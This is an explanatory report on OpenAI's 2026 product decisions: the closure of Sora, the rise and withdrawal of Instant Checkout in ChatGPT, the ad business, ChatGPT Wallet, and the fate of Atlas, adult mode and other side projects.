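The timing counts against the theory that these disputes ended Sora. Complaints about copyright and dead celebrities were loudest in October 2025. In response, OpenAI changed its rules but kept the app open, and in December it signed an agreement with Disney, one of Hollywood's most protective copyright owners. *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025) reported an expert's view that the deal had made OpenAI "indispensable".

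The studios had also taken action against other AI companies. Disney accused Google of large-scale infringement the day before it announced its agreement with OpenAI. In February the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over its Seedance 2.0 video model, the association's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). OpenAI was probably on better terms with Hollywood when it closed Sora than at any time since the app's launch.

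The way OpenAI closed Sora also doesn't fit with a rush to escape legal danger. It left the API running for another six months and kept ChatGPT's image generator, which can raise similar questions about copyrighted characters and fakes. It also abandoned the version for companies, which came with safeguards and had Disney as a willing customer. Dropping that version with the rest makes more sense if OpenAI's main concern was compute rather than copyright.

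OpenAI's management had already heard and overruled concerns about brand and safety when it launched the app, so later changes explain the closure better. By March, fewer people were using the app, OpenAI faced the cost of a new model, and it had fallen further behind its rival Anthropic in coding tools.

The disputes still made Sora more work to run and less attractive to future shareholders, and a company choosing which unprofitable project to cut would naturally start with the one that caused the most trouble. Barrington and Farid listed liability as a cause alongside cost and fading interest, though their cost estimate relied on the doubtful figure of $15 million a day. OpenAI's lawyers may also have given advice that never reached reporters. The available evidence suggests that legal and reputational risk made the decision easier, but that OpenAI would probably have closed Sora anyway.

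Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a non-profit that campaigns against deceptive AI, was glad to see the app go but angry that OpenAI had closed it for business reasons and not because of the harm. In *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* (Field, 2026), he said that Sora had made it normal for people to doubt what they saw, whether it was a joke or footage of a war. He added that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone."

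Gregory is right that closing Sora could not undo what had happened. People had copied Sora videos to other social networks, where OpenAI could not delete them, and competitors offered models that produced better clips. It is harder to show how much of the public's distrust came from Sora, since convincing fakes were spreading before it and would have kept improving without it.

### Talks to bring Sora back

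By September 2026 Peebles had co-founded a new company with Jeffrey Katzenberg, the Hollywood executive who helped found DreamWorks, and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of the file-storage company Dropbox. They planned to train their own video models and sell them to filmmakers, and were talking to investors, according to The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*.

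A month later The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the start-up might get Sora itself. 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), in Chinese, has the fullest summary of the talks. Under the proposal, the start-up would adapt the Sora model and sell software or services based on it to filmmakers. OpenAI would receive shares in the new company. The size of its stake was not public, and neither side had commented.

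The two sides had not agreed on whether the start-up would receive the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A company with the weights can run and modify the model on its own chips. AI developers usually guard their weights closely, but Peebles already knows how OpenAI built and trained Sora, so the weights would reveal less to him than to a stranger.

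The answer also affects who would supply the compute. If the start-up took the weights, it could pay for the chips, and OpenAI could profit from Sora without running it. If OpenAI kept them, it might have to run the model itself, although professional filmmakers would presumably pay more per video than the app's users did. Either arrangement would have no free app or public feed and would be much smaller than the service OpenAI closed.

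The talks fit the view that OpenAI gave up Sora because of its cost but still thought the model had value. They are weaker evidence against the copyright explanation, since handing Sora to another company could transfer some of the legal risk as well as the costs. Neither side appears to have announced a deal by early December 2026.

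## How did buying inside ChatGPT work, and why did it fail?

Instant Checkout failed because few merchants sold through it and few people bought from those that did. Running costs were Sora's main problem, but they don't explain the end of Instant Checkout, since ChatGPT was already answering shoppers' questions and passing an order to a merchant takes very little extra compute.

### Why OpenAI wanted a share of sales

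Before September 2025, ChatGPT could recommend products but sent users to merchants' websites to buy them. Instant Checkout, launched on 29 September, let OpenAI charge the merchant a fee on each sale made in the chat. *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2025) called it a big step towards earning money from ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

OpenAI charged merchants a fee on sales, which suited people who used ChatGPT for free because they didn't have to pay it. The checkout feature also challenged Google, which makes most of its money by sending people to other companies' websites.

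According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), product results were unsponsored and the fee did not affect them. When several merchants sold the same item, however, ChatGPT considered price, quality, availability and whether each merchant offered Instant Checkout. Merchants therefore had a reason to join even if they expected few extra sales. Futurism pointed out that those that stayed out risked losing customers if ChatGPT became a common place to shop.

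### One purchase, from question to delivery

Suppose a user in the United States asked for gifts for somebody who loved ceramics, and ChatGPT suggested a vase from an Etsy seller. The purchase went as follows:

1. OpenAI already had data about the vase. It either copied product information from retailers' websites or received a catalogue from a company such as Shopify, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.
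2. The user tapped "Buy". ChatGPT sent the item's details to the merchant's server, which opened a checkout session, a temporary record of the order.
3. The merchant's server sent back the price, tax and delivery options, or an error message if the vase was out of stock. If the user chose faster delivery, the server calculated a new total.
4. The user confirmed the order, address and payment method. ChatGPT subscribers could use the card that paid for their subscription.
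5. Stripe issued a payment token, a code that stood in for the card number, and ChatGPT passed it to the merchant.
6. The merchant accepted or declined the order. If it accepted, it charged the card through its usual payment company.
7. The merchant shipped the vase and dealt with any returns. It paid OpenAI a fee on the completed sale.

The token let ChatGPT start a payment without showing the merchant the buyer's card details. Stripe tied each token to a single merchant and the total of a single cart, so a thief could not use it at another shop. The sample request on the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* page permits one payment of up to $100 to one named merchant, for one checkout session, before an expiry date.

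The merchant, not OpenAI, was the seller and was legally responsible for the sale. Customers had to complain to the merchant if an item arrived broken.

### What the Agentic Commerce Protocol covered

The protocol set the format of the messages between ChatGPT and the merchant once the user tapped "Buy". It did not determine which products ChatGPT recommended or how much OpenAI charged. Any company could build software with it, but only merchants that OpenAI approved could sell through Instant Checkout.

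OpenAI advertised the protocol as easy to adopt. A merchant that already used Stripe could accept the new payments with "as little as one line of code". That covered the payment, but connecting the merchant's own shop took much more work. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the merchant's server had to handle requests to create, change, complete, cancel and look up an order. The merchant also had to send ChatGPT updates after the sale.

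Merchants had to test the connection and keep records of the results before opening to customers. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* documentation lists tests such as checking that tax and delivery options appear once the user gives an address, and that the total updates correctly when the delivery option changes. Any online shop has to meet these requirements, but retailers had to meet them again for a sales channel with no record of producing sales.

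At launch, users could buy only one item at a time. This limit came from ChatGPT, since the protocol's order message could already hold a list of items. OpenAI said multi-item carts would come next. The grocery delivery company Instacart did get a full cart, in an app that OpenAI presented as the first to offer checkout directly inside ChatGPT. But *OpenAI shifts ChatGPT shopping plans to retailer-run apps* (Mishra, 2026) reports that, for ordinary product listings, OpenAI had still not fully delivered carts or links to loyalty schemes by March 2026, when Google added both to its own shopping tools.

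Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* documentation now names Meta as a co-creator of the protocol and covers managing carts as well as payment.

### How much could OpenAI earn?

At launch, OpenAI described its charge only as "a small fee". From 26 January 2026, Shopify merchants paid 4% of each sale, according to Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics*. OpenAI confirmed the rate to Forrester, but Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce* says it was unclear whether other merchants would pay the same.

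Suppose 1,000 people saw an $80 product with a "Buy" button and 2% of them bought it. The merchant would make 20 sales totaling $1,600, and OpenAI would collect a 4% fee of $64, or about six cents for each person who saw the product. The price and conversion rate are assumptions, but the 4% fee is documented.

With fees this small, OpenAI would have needed enormous sales through ChatGPT to earn significant revenue. Answering free users' questions cost it about $4 billion in 2025, by the higher of the two estimates given earlier. A 4% fee would cover that only if people bought $100 billion of goods a year through ChatGPT. Shopify's merchants together sold about that much in the first three months of 2026, according to Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026).

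At $80 a purchase, each of ChatGPT's roughly 850 million non-paying users would have to buy about three things every two years. But most of those users live outside the United States, the only country where Instant Checkout worked.

### How many merchants joined?

OpenAI said at launch that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". Glossier, a make-up brand, and Skims, Kim Kardashian's clothing company, were among the first to try the technology, in November. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference on 3 March 2026 that "about a dozen" of its merchants were using it, according to Sagan (2026) in *Shopify opened the AI shopping floodgates. So far, not much has happened*.

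Finkelstein's number is approximate. About a month earlier, Shopify had told Forrester that closer to 30 merchants were live and that the number was rising. But Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* took the dozen to include merchants selling through Google's and Microsoft's chatbots, in which case ChatGPT may have had fewer. By any of these counts, OpenAI had connected at most about three in every 100,000 of the Shopify merchants it had promised.

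The tiny number of Shopify merchants is better evidence of OpenAI's slow progress than of merchants' lack of interest. Finkelstein blamed the AI companies for the delay and said Shopify was waiting for them to "continue opening the doors". The Decoder, summarising The Information's reporting, wrote that OpenAI had to connect each retailer individually.

### What happened when people could buy?

Etsy and Walmart give a better idea of demand because both offered a large choice of goods. Etsy had millions of items available from the start, but a spokesperson said in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) that it did not see a large volume of sales. ChatGPT was more useful to Etsy as a source of visitors to its own site.

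Walmart (2025) announced on 14 October that its customers would soon be able to "simply chat and buy". From November it offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart* report. That was a small part of the roughly half a billion items that Walmart and the outside sellers on its site offer.

The best-known result comes from Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI shopping projects. He told WIRED that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

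Danker's comparison has limits. The published accounts don't give the two conversion rates, which could have been 1% and 3%, or 3% and 9%. The products sold in the chat may also have differed from those that required a click, and people who click through to a shop have already shown some interest in buying. But the gap is large, and Danker's company had the sales data and no obvious reason to make its own project look bad.

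Danker had already told investors on 4 March that Walmart would replace the feature within a month. In the transcript, Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), he calls it "the most rudimentary version" of shopping in a chatbot. He also says that the two products people bought most from Walmart in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements, whereas searches in Walmart's own app led mostly to groceries such as bananas and milk. Danker guessed that the supplement sales began with questions about health, for example from people starting weight-loss drugs. If so, ChatGPT was producing some sales that Walmart might not otherwise have made.

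Other figures for conversion inside ChatGPT are much less reliable. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) put the rate below 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. My Amazon Guy, an agency for online sellers, mentioned "early reports" of rates as high as 15.9%. Neither ChatGPT figure has a traceable origin.

Some favourable statistics cover people who use an AI tool and then buy on the merchant's own site rather than inside ChatGPT. Adobe found that such shoppers were around 30% more likely to buy, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Shopify introduces 4% Agentic Commerce fee*. Marketing Brew reported Finkelstein's claim that conversion doubled when AI searches used Shopify's catalogue, but this also concerned visits to merchants' own sites. These figures fit Walmart's experience that ChatGPT could help people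 choose a product, but they were more likely to pay for it somewhere familiar.

Even this traffic was small. Northbeam, a firm that analyses online sales, found that AI search supplied 0.15% of visits to its clients' websites by the end of 2025, up from 0.01%. Shopify's orders from AI chats grew fifteenfold from January 2025, but an analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar told Sagan they had started from practically zero.

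### Did users want to buy in a chat?

Gehan and Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Scales Back Shopping Plans for ChatGPT*, for The Information, that OpenAI's staff had realised people were researching products in ChatGPT without buying them there. The claim comes from one unnamed person familiar with the project, but Etsy's low sales support it.

A survey by Forrester in March supports this. Among people who regularly used chatbots and similar tools, buying something was the least common use, while asking general questions and researching products were the most common. But the survey covered Britain and Canada as well as the United States, and Instant Checkout was available only to Americans, so some of the people who said they didn't buy in ChatGPT couldn't have done so.

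People may have avoided buying in the chat because the checkout was poor. Danker said Walmart's customers feared receiving five boxes if they bought five things one at a time. Many already had other items in their Walmart carts, which Instant Checkout could not access, and did not want to place a separate order for one more.

The one-item limit is a less convincing explanation for Etsy. People often go there for a single gift, and goods from different sellers usually arrive in separate parcels anyway. If the limit had been the main obstacle, Etsy should have done fairly well. Its results suggest that many people weren't ready to buy in a chatbot even when they wanted only one item.

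Lack of trust may have been part of the reason. An Expedia executive told Modern Retail that travellers liked planning trips with AI but wanted to book with a brand they knew would help if something went wrong. Expedia has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. A shopper who has just discovered a product in a chat may want to read the shop's returns policy before paying.

### What did merchants want that OpenAI didn't offer?

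Large retailers had doubts early on. In October 2025 an executive at a specialty retailer told Modern Retail what Instant Checkout needed before it was "ready for prime time", including live stock levels, coupons, loyalty points, in-store pickup and customer data. It never met those requirements.

Merchants' lack of customer data was a particular problem. OpenAI had promised users to give merchants only the information they needed to complete an order. This protected shoppers' privacy, but merchants learned little about how people had found and chosen a product. An Etsy spokesperson said that Instant Checkout mainly let the company see a transaction after it had happened, according to Mishra. An app of its own inside ChatGPT could give Etsy more information earlier.

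Retailers also earn money by persuading customers to add to their orders. When a shopper buys protein powder on Walmart's site, Walmart can suggest a shaker bottle, apply membership benefits and add the powder to the groceries already in the cart. Danker told investors that Walmart wanted to do all of this inside ChatGPT, with customers logged in to their Walmart accounts. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the market research firm Circana, feared that a retailer that couldn't do this would only supply goods on request.

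OpenAI and Stripe had tried to address such concerns by leaving payment, delivery and customer service to the merchant. But the merchant took over only after the customer had chosen a product, so merchants still did most of the work of a sale while losing their best chance to influence what the customer bought.

### Stock, tax and the work of connecting shops

According to Forrester, ChatGPT sometimes showed items that were out of stock, or exclusive products that the merchant had never meant to sell there. The protocol let the merchant's server report that an item was unavailable, but only after the user had tapped "Buy", so a user who had picked an unavailable item had to start again.

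Futurism listed other duties of running a shop, such as handling refunds and cancellations, preventing fraud and complying with consumer protection law. Merchants handled many of these under OpenAI's design, but a failed order in ChatGPT would still reflect badly on it. Because few people were buying, OpenAI had little reason to put more engineers on the problem.

The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that as of February OpenAI had not built a way to collect and pay state sales taxes. This conflicts with Stripe's statement at launch that merchants would calculate and pay the tax themselves. One possible explanation is that OpenAI worried it would count as an online marketplace, which many US states make responsible for tax on its sellers' goods. Neither OpenAI nor Stripe has explained the discrepancy.

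These difficulties help explain why OpenAI connected so few shops. They don't explain as well why Walmart and Etsy sold little even after they were connected.

### Was the fee too high?

The 4% fee came on top of Shopify's payment charge, commonly 2.9% plus 30 cents. On an $80 sale, the merchant would pay $3.20 to OpenAI and $2.62 to Shopify, or about 7.3% in total. Amazon typically takes 15%.

In *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee if customers buy*, Choudhary (2026) quoted a payments consultant who thought OpenAI's fee was reasonable because it was close to what small merchants already paid to process cards. But Choudhary also noted that merchants had to pay both fees. On the $80 sale, OpenAI's fee more than doubled the cost of taking payment. Google and Microsoft charged nothing at the time for sales through their chatbots.

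The fee would have mattered most to shops with low profit margins. A merchant that normally makes a $4 profit on an $80 sale would have had 80 cents left after the fee. For most merchants, though, losing sales would have cost far more than the fee. The table compares 1,000 shoppers who could buy in ChatGPT with 1,000 who clicked through to a merchant's site. It assumes an $80 product, a 2% conversion rate in the chat and, based on Walmart's result, a rate three times as high on the site.

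| | In ChatGPT | On the merchant's site |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 20 | 60 |
| Sales | $1,600 | $4,800 |
| Payment charges | $52 | $157 |
| OpenAI's fee | $64 | $0 |
| Left for the merchant, before other costs | $1,484 | $4,643 |

The merchant would be more than $3,100 worse off selling in the chat, and OpenAI's fee would account for only $64 of that. Even with no fee, the merchant would do better sending shoppers to its own site. The example probably exaggerates the gap, since people who click through are likely to be keener buyers, but the fee would still be a small part of it.

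The fee is also an unlikely cause because Shopify merchants began paying it less than six weeks before OpenAI withdrew the feature, when hardly any of them were connected. OpenAI had dropped the fee by April, according to Sagan.

### OpenAI's explanation

On 24 March, OpenAI said that Instant Checkout had lacked flexibility and that it wanted to give merchants a choice of ways to sell. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) reported that OpenAI was "deprioritizing" Instant Checkout as a standalone offering, which meant removing it.

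OpenAI's explanation is true but incomplete. Retailers had asked for carts, loyalty schemes and control over how they presented their goods, and one standard checkout could not provide all of that. But OpenAI left out the low sales, which several people involved in the project described to Modern Retail and other outlets. If customers had been buying in large numbers, OpenAI would have had good reason to add the missing features, and retailers would have had more reason to tolerate the limits until it did.

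Low demand is therefore the most likely reason OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, and the checkout's limits probably reduced demand. The size of that effect is unknown because OpenAI ended the feature after about five months, before most users had seen a version with a full cart, their loyalty points and a wide choice of shops.

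## What replaced Instant Checkout?

OpenAI replaced Instant Checkout with better tools for choosing products and left payment to the merchants. It stopped charging a fee on sales, but its advertising business grew quickly. In November 2026 it returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) buy things from a shop's existing website.

### Shopping in ChatGPT after 24 March

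Under the new design, a user can upload a photograph to find a matching lounge chair, then narrow the results by giving their budget or saying what they dislike. They can compare a few chairs side by side before going to the merchant's own checkout.

These comparisons depend on accurate product data, which had been a weakness of Instant Checkout. Merchants could send their data through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, either directly or through companies they already used, such as Salesforce or Stripe. OpenAI took Shopify merchants' data from Shopify's catalogue, so those merchants had nothing to set up. OpenAI planned to add local stock and delivery estimates later.

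A retailer that wanted more than a listing could build an app inside ChatGPT, as Walmart did. Walmart's app worked only in web browsers at first, with iPhone and Android versions to follow. Walmart built it around Sparky, its shopping assistant, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Turns ChatGPT Into a Platform Play*. A customer who asked ChatGPT for advice could therefore end up talking to Walmart's assistant.

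Apps suit large retailers, which already have loyalty schemes and engineers to connect them. A small Shopify merchant could rely on its ordinary online shop.

### Who gained and who lost control?

Merchants gained the most. Customers now came to the merchant's own site or app before paying, so the merchant could collect data about them and suggest other goods, as large retailers had wanted.

OpenAI still controlled the conversation in which a user decided what to buy. It chose which products to show, and a merchant could not see everything a shopper had asked before clicking. But because customers now paid elsewhere, OpenAI could no longer see the sale directly and would presumably learn about it only if the merchant reported it.

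OpenAI also gave up its fee, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there* noted that the change cut into its potential revenue. The immediate loss was small because few people had bought anything. Shoppers could no longer pay different merchants with one saved card, but they could now fill a cart and collect loyalty points.

### How OpenAI earns money without a sales fee

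A sales fee brings in money only when somebody buys through ChatGPT. With advertising, OpenAI can also earn money from a user who compares chairs in ChatGPT and buys one in a shop a week later. Advertising therefore suits a service people use mainly for research. OpenAI told advertisers in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as planning a renovation or choosing software.

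ChatGPT's advertising business began as a trial in February. Its annualised revenue rose from just over $100 million in March to $1 billion by 31 August. It reached $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

The latest figure is the clearest sign of a link between OpenAI's advertising and shopping, but it is a poor guide to a normal month. Brands spend heavily on ads around Cyber Monday, and annualising a busy period assumes that the whole year will be as busy. Friar's reported remarks don't include the period she used. The $2 billion figure is therefore safer. It equals about 6% of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026, up from less than 0.5% of annualised revenue in March. The true share in November was probably somewhat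 below 6%, because OpenAI's total revenue had grown during the year.

Even so, ads were bringing in far more than the checkout fee was likely to. At $2 billion a year, ad revenue would cover half of the higher estimate of what it cost to serve free users in 2025, or about 70% of the lower one. But ChatGPT's weekly audience has since grown from 900 million to 1.2 billion, so the cost may have changed.

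Much of the growth seems to have come from smaller advertisers. OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers in October, up from 20,000 in late August, and sold ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Dividing annualised revenue by the number of advertisers gives about $50,000 each in August and at most $20,000 in the autumn, a large fall even though the dates don't match exactly.

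It is less certain that the ads work. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that a few days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results. Many of the newer advertisers may still have been experimenting, and some of them will stop paying if the ads don't lead to sales.

Advertising also creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI helps users compare products while selling ads to companies that make or stock them, and users can't easily check whether the ad sales affect its recommendations. OpenAI said in 2025 that its product results were unsponsored, but it now has more money at stake in keeping advertisers happy.

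### The Visa partnership

OpenAI began returning to payments in June 2026, when it agreed to connect its agents to Visa's payment network. Less than three months earlier, it had said it would focus on product discovery. A user might tell ChatGPT to reorder paper towels or find wireless headphones for under $150, and the agent would complete the purchase.

The Visa partnership offered a way to avoid the slow work of connecting merchants one at a time. In principle, an agent could pay at any of the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Many of those are physical shops that an agent working online can't use, but Instant Checkout had reached only a few dozen Shopify merchants at most.

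Visa would also take on work that OpenAI had struggled with or avoided. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reported that Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, in which a card company returns a buyer's money after a dispute. Users would be able to cap how much an agent spends, limit which merchants it buys from and require it to ask for approval. The companies also had business uses in mind, such as paying invoices or letting Codex buy the computing services it needed for a task.

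At that point the companies had no product. They gave no launch date or price and had not decided what users would see. Rubail Birwadker, a Visa executive, told Axios that what people learn from AI models influences more than one in five transactions. Visa has an interest in promoting the idea, and a figure about advice doesn't show that people want an agent to pay for them, which is where Instant Checkout had failed. Fortune (2026) reported that another Visa executive expected people to take time to trust agents with their shopping.

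### Business profiles and business agents

On 10 November OpenAI launched Business Hub, where a company can claim its profile in ChatGPT and correct details such as prices and availability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that businesses could also see how often ChatGPT mentioned them. This gave merchants some of the information they had lacked under Instant Checkout, though a count of mentions is much less informative than a customer's account history.

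OpenAI also introduced Business Agents, which answer customers' questions about a company's goods and services. They let a small shop offer something like Walmart's Sparky without building its own app. At first OpenAI offered them only to eligible online shops and online service companies in the United States. Both products were free at launch, according to *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles* (Kanchwala, 2026). OpenAI may still benefit indirectly, because a merchant that keeps its profile up to date and sees how often it appears is an obvious customer for ads.

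EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described the launch as part of OpenAI's move away from checkout. Two days after that article appeared, OpenAI launched a new way to pay.

### How a ChatGPT Wallet purchase works

OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and released it on 13 November. It works through "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents. The account in Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, together with OpenAI's own description, gives the following steps:

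1. The user adds a card to the wallet once.
2. The user asks their dot to buy something, and the dot prepares an order with the merchant.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
4. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint. This creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy.
5. The payment network issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date.
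6. The dot pays with the token through the merchant's existing checkout, and the charge goes to the user's real card.
7. The merchant delivers the goods and handles any return. The user keeps the card's usual rewards and its protection in eligible disputes, for example over a faulty item.

Instant Checkout also used tokens, but merchants had to build a connection to ChatGPT to receive orders. A Wallet token has the same parts as an ordinary card, so a merchant's checkout can accept it without that connection. Neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card number, which limits the damage if somebody steals the merchant's records or tricks the agent.

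The record of approval matters if a customer later says they never ordered an item. Without it, the merchant and the card company would have to work out whether the customer had changed their mind or the agent had made a mistake.

### Where Wallet doesn't work

OpenAI restricted Wallet to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible US-issued card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the company wanted to start with a small group and learn from it.

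Even these subscribers can't use it everywhere. Retailers have spent years blocking automated shoppers, such as programs that buy up scarce goods for resale, and their defences may not distinguish the agent from unwanted programs. A site may not load for the agent, or a fraud system may cancel an order the user approved.

In a published guide, OpenAI asks merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, which checks a bot's identity from its digital signature. It is also working with fraud-prevention companies such as Riskified and Forter. Merchants no longer have to build a new checkout, but some have to adjust their security.

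Other companies block agents on purpose. Amazon prevents them from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced two days before the launch that it would stop them from booking tickets (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Better technical standards won't change these decisions. Amazon sells advertising on its site, so it has a strong commercial reason to want customers to visit in person rather than through an agent.

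### Did OpenAI reverse its decision?

Bloomberg described ChatGPT Wallet as a renewed push into AI shopping, in a report carried in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on payments, instead called it "the next step" after product discovery, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The table compares Wallet with the two earlier designs.

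| | Instant Checkout | March 2026 design | ChatGPT Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who completes the order | The user, in ChatGPT | The user, on the merchant's site or app | An agent, after the user approves |
| What the merchant must do | Build and test a connection | Supply product data; an app is optional | Let agents through its security |
| OpenAI's fee on sales | 4% for Shopify merchants | None | None for now |
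| Who can use it | Users in the US | Free users and subscribers | Pro subscribers in the US |

OpenAI reversed its decision to leave payment entirely to others, but it did not bring back the checkout it had withdrawn. Wallet keeps the main change from March, the use of the merchant's own checkout. It also deals with several faults of Instant Checkout: the merchant's system calculates tax and confirms stock as it would for any customer, a user can approve more than one item at a time, and OpenAI doesn't have to connect each shop.

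The change is less attractive for merchants such as Walmart that want to influence what people buy, because a dot visits the shop in the customer's place and there is little point in showing it a tempting offer. OpenAI promised that users would keep their card rewards, but made no such promise about shops' loyalty points.

It is also unclear whether people want to buy through Wallet. The agent finds items and fills in forms, but users must still check and approve every order. OpenAI expects users eventually to let the agent handle whole purchases within limits on spending, time or type of goods, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). That would save users more effort but require more trust, and buying through ChatGPT was unpopular even when users chose the product and placed the order themselves.

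OpenAI had apparently not published any figures on Wallet purchases by early December, three weeks after the launch. Its Cyber Monday figure covers advertising only. Early results will be hard to generalise, because people who pay for ChatGPT's most expensive plan are probably more willing than most users to let it act for them. The most useful numbers would be how many users buy a second time and how often merchants' systems reject an approved order.

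## Which other projects were stopped, merged or postponed?

After OpenAI gave up Sora and Instant Checkout, commentators drew up longer lists of its "side quests". But the widely quoted part of Fidji Simo's warning doesn't name any product, so a project's place on such a list is weak evidence that OpenAI cut it. In April, *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) counted nine side projects and classed only two as shut: Sora and adult mode (a plan to allow sexual conversations in ChatGPT).

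The table shows the status of adult mode and six other projects as of early December 2026. OpenAI merged one into ChatGPT and shelved another before launch, but it doesn't appear to have abandoned the rest.

| Project | What it was | Spring 2026 | Late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | A web browser with ChatGPT built in | Candidate for scaling back, then part of the superapp plan | Stopped working in August; main functions moved to ChatGPT | Folded into another product |
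| Adult mode | Sexual conversations for adults | Shelved in late March | No launch date | Postponed indefinitely |
| Hardware device | A gadget designed with Jony Ive | Release already put back to 2027 | In development, with a lawsuit from Apple | Continued, behind schedule |
| Robotics | Research on robots for household tasks | Due to receive more resources | No known cut | Continued |
| ChatGPT Health | Answers based on users' medical records | Active in April | No known closure | Apparently continued |
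| Pulse | Updates based on a user's past chats | No known cut | No known closure | Apparently continued |
| Jobs platform | A service matching employers with workers skilled in AI | Due by mid-2026 | No sign of a launch | Apparently postponed |

### From Atlas to the superapp

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025. Users could ask ChatGPT about the web page they were reading, let it remember sites they had visited, or have it carry out tasks online. In March, EMARKETER's *OpenAI shifts product focus to business, productivity tools* listed Atlas among the projects OpenAI could scale back.

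Within days the Wall Street Journal reported a more specific plan, to merge Atlas with ChatGPT and Codex in the superapp. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), Simo told staff in a memo that spreading work across too many apps had slowed the company down, and then confirmed the plan publicly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, temporarily took charge of the work. Anthropic already offered its chatbot, its coding agent and its agent for office work in one desktop app.

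Merging the products made sense because an agent often needs several of them for one job. To produce a report on competitors' prices, for example, an agent has to read websites, run code to compare the numbers, and write up the result. With three separate apps, the user might have to transfer the work from one to the next. OpenAI had also learned that people could overlook an agent they didn't understand. The agent mode it released for ChatGPT in 2025 reportedly lost most of its users because they didn't know what it was for.

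OpenAI released the superapp on 9 July as a redesigned ChatGPT desktop app. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) reports that users could chat, give programming tasks to Codex, browse the web, and hand other work to a new general-purpose agent called ChatGPT Work. A feature called Sites built small web apps, such as project trackers and dashboards. Another, Computer Use, let ChatGPT click, type and move files in other programs, once or on a schedule, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* (2026). OpenAI had shipped the main parts of the March plan within four months, although some features depended on a user's subscription and region.

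On the same day, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. Users had about a month to save their bookmarks, which did not move to ChatGPT automatically. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explained how to export them and import them into Google Chrome.

Many headlines treated Atlas as another failure, and widely shared jokes listed it with Sora among "dead" projects. Engadget argued instead that OpenAI had come to see browsing as a feature of ChatGPT rather than a separate product. That matches what the software does, since the new app kept tabs, downloads and the ability to log in to websites. But OpenAI had also hoped to win people away from Chrome, and it gave up that goal. It now offers a ChatGPT extension for Chrome, so it depends on Google's browser to reach Chrome users.

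### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults, on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times in the week it closed Sora that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026).

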